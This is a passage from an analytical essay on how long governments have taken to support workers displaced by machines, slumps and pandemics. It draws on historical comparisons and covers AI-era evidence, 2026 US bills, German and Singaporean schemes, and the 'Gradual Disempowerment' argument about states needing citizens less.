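| Americans displaced by automation | Coal jobs start to fall, about 1948 | Congressional hearings, 1955 | Manpower Training Act, 1962 | Courses, 1962 | 7, 7, 0 |
| Americans displaced by imports | No clear date | Presidential commission, 1954 | Trade Expansion Act, 1962 | First approvals, 1969 | ?, 8, 7 |
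| Americans out of work in the pandemic | Closures, March 2020 | Same month | Emergency benefits, same month | 2020 | 0, 0, 0 |

Governments took between seven and 23 years to acknowledge that a machine was ruining a trade, but two years or less to acknowledge a slump, a demobilisation or a pandemic. They often acknowledged a problem without acting on it. Parliament, for example, investigated the spinners, the cloth finishers and the weavers without passing a law in favour of any of them. An average of the delays between acknowledgement and action would leave these groups out, because no action followed, and would make governments look faster than they were.

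The table also overstates how long some people went without support. A spinner could apply to her parish as soon as her work stopped, because the Old Poor Law was already in force. In one case, protection came before the job losses, when Congress safeguarded railway workers in the same 1933 act that encouraged railways to share services. A government can protect workers in advance more easily when its own policy is about to eliminate the jobs, since it knows which employers will be affected and when.

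### Forty-nine years or six

Congress passed the Social Security Act 49 years after the federal Bureau of Labor had blamed machines for unemployment, but six years after the crash of 1929. American governments seem to have neglected displaced workers for half a century if the delay is counted from the Bureau's claim, but to have acted fairly quickly once millions of people were out of work if it is counted from the crash.

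| Starting event | Years to the Act of 1935 | Years to benefits in most states, 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal report blames machines, 1886 | 49 | 52 |
| Severe depression begins, 1893 | 42 | 45 |
| First state insurance bill, 1916 | 19 | 22 |
| Wall Street crash, 1929 | 6 | 9 |
| Roosevelt appoints a committee, 1934 | 1 | 4 |

The Act's drafters were planning for future slumps and expected most claimants to find work again soon, but the 49-year figure counts the Act as a response to the problem the bureau had described. A better measure of how long the United States took to legislate for workers displaced by machines is the 76 years to the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962.

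The six-year figure suits a slump better, but it only counts the time until the law passed. The Act required states to collect contributions for two years before paying benefits, so that their funds would have reserves. Wisconsin had started earlier and paid the country's first benefit in August 1936, while most other states began paying during 1938. Someone who lost a job in 1930 and never found another could get federal relief money from 1933, but never qualified for insurance. Congress did not extend coverage to most farm workers until 1976, 47 years after the crash.

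The choice of starting date also distorts comparisons between countries. Britain passed its insurance law in 1911, 27 years after the slump of 1884. The United States passed its law in 1935, six years after the crash of 1929, so it appears to have responded much faster even though it legislated 24 years later than Britain. If the American count starts from the depression of 1893 instead, the delay is 42 years and Britain appears faster.

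### What shortens the wait

Governments seem to decide fastest when a sudden shock threatens many people at once. The British government introduced the out-of-work donation in the month of the armistice, and Congress passed emergency benefits about two weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency in March 2020. No law came so quickly for a trade that lost its work gradually. But a shock isn't enough, since the American depression of 1893 led to no national scheme. Emergency measures also tend to end with the emergency. The donation was temporary, and the special pandemic benefits expired in September 2021.

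Better statistics probably help governments recognize job loss sooner, but they have had little effect on decisions. The hand-loom weavers' case was unusually well documented for its time, yet the Commons refused even to consider a minimum-wage bill.

Existing agencies mainly shorten the delivery lag. Britain already had employment exchanges that could handle claims in 1918, and American states had unemployment offices in 2020. But the American offices had never covered the self-employed, and many states took weeks longer to pay them. The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards writes that the regular system was so inadequate that Congress had to build a new programme. According to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*, the expansion raised the share of unemployed people receiving benefits to as much as 88 per cent. But the share was 90 per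 cent in California and only 25 per cent in Florida, so the results of the same federal law could vary widely between state systems.

An agency cannot deliver aid quickly if the law requires it to establish something difficult first. Trade Adjustment Assistance had officials in place long before 1969, but they had to trace each job loss to its cause. The Civil Works Administration required much less of applicants and employed four million people within about two months.

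The right to vote has a less certain effect on how quickly governments respond. Most of Britain's spinners, weavers and farm labourers could not vote, and neither could most of the Black sharecroppers whom Congress left out of unemployment insurance. This fits the idea that governments neglect people who cannot vote them out. But most urban working men in Britain could vote from 1867 and most rural ones from 1884, and Britain had no national unemployment insurance until 1911. American factory workers could vote throughout the 49 years from 1886 to 1935, when Congress created unemployment insurance. Voters who have lost their trade are usually too few to decide a national election, though they can matter in a particular district, as Senator Douglas found in the depressed areas of Illinois.

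These comparisons rest on about a dozen episodes, and the conditions often occurred together. By 1918 Britain had been through a shock, set up employment exchanges and greatly expanded its electorate, so the speed of its response cannot be credited to any one of these.

### How far the response to AI has got

A start date is even harder to choose for AI than for earlier machines. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but that did not necessarily displace anyone. American white-collar employment has fallen since April 2023, though AI may not be the cause. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders published a report in which the minority staff of a Senate committee warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. If that counts as official acknowledgement, the recognition lag was just under three years from ChatGPT's release. But the report was a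 forecast, whereas the inquiries of 1780 and 1827 dealt with distress that already existed.

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) says that AI's effects on work were barely on the American policy agenda until 2026. One reason was low unemployment, and another was that nobody could separate AI's influence from that of tariffs, interest rates and earlier over-hiring. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that in July a Republican and a Democratic senator were pressing for better figures. A bill in Congress would make employers disclose layoffs related to AI.

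Even with better payroll data, a government that relied on early figures could overestimate the lasting loss of jobs. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) points out that payroll statistics record job losses at established firms promptly but record new kinds of work late, because founders often work unpaid for some time before they hire anyone. During the spread of computers, for instance, firms that opened in 1978 or later employed 42 per cent of American workers by 1998.

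In data up to early 2026, Esposito and Zhang found no sign that industries more exposed to language models were losing or creating jobs at different rates from others. Their model predicts this if firms adopt AI gradually, but they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls. In their simulations, a sudden jump in AI's efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 per cent, while the same gain spread over seven years never cuts them by more than about a quarter of one per cent. A gradual change would do less harm on average, but it would lack the sudden shock that has usually made governments act.

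### What members of parliament propose

Politicians are already arguing about AI and work, but they seldom discuss support for people who lose their jobs. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches made in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They found 19,411 that mentioned AI or automation by searching for related terms in each language, then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 about work, or about one in 285 of all the speeches. They also used the model to record what each speaker wanted governments to do.

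| Response | Share of mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2 per cent | Infrastructure, help for firms that adopt AI |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8 per cent | Limits on surveillance, bans, robot taxes |
| Training | 20.6 per cent | Reskilling, lessons in using AI |
| Compensation | 2.3 per cent | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income |

The measurement seems fairly reliable. A researcher coded 538 speeches by hand, and the model's labels matched the researcher's for 97.8 per cent of them on whether the speech concerned AI and work. Agreement on the proposed response was lower but still good.

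Speakers from every family of parties rarely mentioned compensation, and those who did were mostly on the left. About two-thirds of all mentions concerned income support and the rest shorter working hours. Speakers on the radical left usually described AI as a threat and wanted to restrict it. Conservatives, liberals and the radical right mostly described it as an opportunity, even though earlier research had found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for the radical right.

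The 2.3 per cent figure understates politicians' interest in displaced workers because it excludes training, which many of those workers would also need. Including training raises the figure to 22.9 per cent, though some of the training was for future AI specialists. The regulation figure overstates the interest in protecting jobs, because its largest topic was copyright and the creative industries. Only about a quarter of the regulation responses, or roughly 6 per cent of all responses, concerned safeguards against displacement.

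Chueri and Törnberg suggest that compensation is rare because AI has not yet produced a large, recognisable group of losers. If so, its share should rise when more people lose their jobs. Earlier episodes support this, since governments rarely offered displaced workers an income before the losses were widespread. But nobody has coded the speeches of the 1820s or 1920s in the same way, so we can't tell whether 2.3 per cent is unusually low. The study also ends before the American bills of late 2026, and speeches don't reliably predict laws.

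### People who are never hired

A large group of people harmed by AI may be slow to form if employers respond to the technology by hiring fewer people. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a new nonprofit. The two organisations estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. They attribute the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

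The report does not attribute the whole gap to AI. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The fall began only five months after ChatGPT's release, which is probably too soon for AI to have started it. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. Job advertisements provide better evidence of AI's role. In industries that use AI heavily, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while across the economy it had hardly changed.

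RAISE US has its own interest in the subject. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that the organisation has more than $500 million to spend on training and related programmes, and that its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Companies that sell AI may prefer a debate about training to one about restricting their products, though this doesn't make RAISE US's figures wrong.

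American unemployment insurance does little for people who are never hired. It covers workers who have lost a job and earned enough recently, generally measured over a 12-month period. Suppose two accounting firms each employ ten juniors at $1,000 a week, and new software lets each firm manage with eight. The first firm lays two people off. If the state pays half their wages for up to 26 weeks, they can receive $26,000 in total. The second firm waits for two juniors to leave and does not replace them. The two graduates who would have filled those places receive nothing, although the software has removed the same number of jobs at each firm.

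English bootmaking shrank in a similar way, as young men stopped entering the trade. Governments have trouble recognising when young people struggle to find work, because layoff counts leave out anyone who has never had a job. Some graduates stay in education or take work that does not need a degree, so they may not appear in the unemployment figures either. Even if all 1.5 million missing workers were counted as unemployed, the American unemployment rate would rise by less than one percentage point.

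For the same reason, a programme for people displaced by AI could not easily reach new graduates. A laid-off accountant might be able to show that software took over the job, but a graduate cannot show that a particular firm would have made an offer. Equitable Growth mentions a jobseeker's allowance as a possible solution. It would pay a modest weekly sum to people who are looking for work but do not qualify for unemployment insurance. Australia and New Zealand have long paid tax-funded benefits that do not depend on past contributions. The main objection is cost, since an allowance would also go to many new graduates who were about to find jobs anyway. About 1.2 million Americans complete a bachelor's degree each year.

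Irwin and Brown report that the economist Gene Sperling, a former adviser to three presidents, prefers to create jobs in care, education and public services, using revenue from AI's productivity gains. This would help people who had never been hired as well as those laid off, because applicants would not need an employment record.

### What governments have enacted

Members of Congress introduced several bills about AI and jobs in the second half of 2026.

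- In August, Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) announced a House bill to protect workers from mass unemployment caused by AI.
- In September, Senator Mark Kelly proposed an "AI Horizon Fund", paid for by a tax on large technology companies. According to supporters quoted in Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), it would finance training, paid work that leads to a qualification, and a stronger safety net.
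- In October, Senator Ron Wyden proposed national minimum standards for unemployment insurance and wider eligibility. Blake reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent.

Wyden's proposal to widen eligibility could help people the present system excludes, but unemployment might never approach 8.5 per cent if AI eliminated one occupation while other employers kept hiring. Third Way, a centrist think tank, proposes federal wage insurance and triggers tied to a jump in layoffs. A layoff trigger would act faster than one based on the unemployment rate, but it would not respond to a fall in hiring.

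There is disagreement about whether to create new programmes. *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), a brief from NELP, which campaigns for low-paid workers, argues against repeating what Congress did in the pandemic, when it added another programme to a weak unemployment insurance system. Past delays in delivering aid support repairing the system before a crisis, so that agencies can pay people as soon as they claim.

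By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these bills. Its most important recent law on support for people out of work, the budget act of 2025, instead made deep cuts to food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Both programs are passive responses that displaced workers may have to rely on.

In 2025 Illinois barred AI from replacing community college teachers and mental health professionals, according to Brookings. California law defines community college faculty as human. These laws are the nearest modern equivalents of the old limits on machines. Like the Tudor ban on gig mills, some have aims besides saving jobs, such as protecting patients and students. They cover few occupations and don't help people who have already lost their jobs. New York legislators have proposed, but not enacted, a tax on companies that replace workers.

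Germany and Singapore have gone further in supporting workers, although neither designed its measures only for AI. Since April 2024 Germany has paid a training allowance, the *Qualifizierungsgeld*, to employees whose jobs are at risk from structural change. The employer keeps them on and pays for the course, and the federal employment agency replaces 60 per cent of the net pay they lose while studying, or 67 per cent if they have children. A firm usually qualifies only if at least a fifth of its workforce needs retraining, or a tenth in smaller firms. Support can begin before anyone is dismissed, but only if the employer takes part.

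Singapore long refused to pay unemployment benefits. In April 2025 it began to offer up to 6,000 Singapore dollars over six months to people who had lost their jobs involuntarily. To qualify, they must have earned no more than 5,000 dollars a month and must take part in activities such as job searches or training. The payments fall from at most 1,500 dollars in the first month to 750 in each of the last three. Applicants must have worked for at least six of the previous twelve months, so this scheme also leaves out people who have never been hired.

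### Whether governments would still protect workers they did not need

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that governments will eventually act, which would make delay a more serious problem. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them to support the economy, pay taxes, and staff government offices, the police and the army. Governments that need skilled workers and willing soldiers have had reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. On this view, elections are only part of what makes a government responsive.

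AI could weaken each of these links. If machines did most of the work, strikes would lose their force, and a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies, so it would lose less revenue when citizens were poor or badly educated. Automated surveillance and weapons could make it less dependent on soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can ignore much of its population. Elections might continue but have less influence over what governments did. People would then lose power to demand support when they most needed it.

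Parts of the historical record fit this argument. Many countries adopted unemployment insurance after wars in which they needed millions of soldiers and munitions workers. Unions, which are central to power-resources theory, can likewise bargain only if employers need their members.

But the need for labour has also given governments a reason to withhold help. In 1834, when Britain depended heavily on its workers, Parliament made poor relief harsher to push people into jobs. In the American South, planters who needed cheap labour had reason to oppose benefits for farm workers. A government that no longer needed people to work would have less reason to keep benefits low and short-lived, but it might not pay any at all.

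Pensioners are a second difficulty for the argument. Rich democracies spend more on pensioners than on the unemployed, although most pensioners will never work again. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and their children do not want to support them alone. This suggests votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in countries where most other adults still work, pay taxes and can strike, and that workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw one.

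Scholars also disagree about rentier states. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil and mineral wealth to make governments more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy with strong unions before it found oil, and it has kept a generous welfare state since. Its experience suggests that rights established beforehand can survive a new source of income, but it is not a full test, because Norway still needs its people to work and collects a great deal of tax from them.

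The argument also assumes that AI will replace human labour across nearly the whole economy. If new kinds of work appear, as they did with computers, governments will still need workers and still face the older problem of ruined trades. The episodes since 1600 cannot show what would happen if AI did replace nearly all labour, because in all of them the state still depended on most of its people's work.
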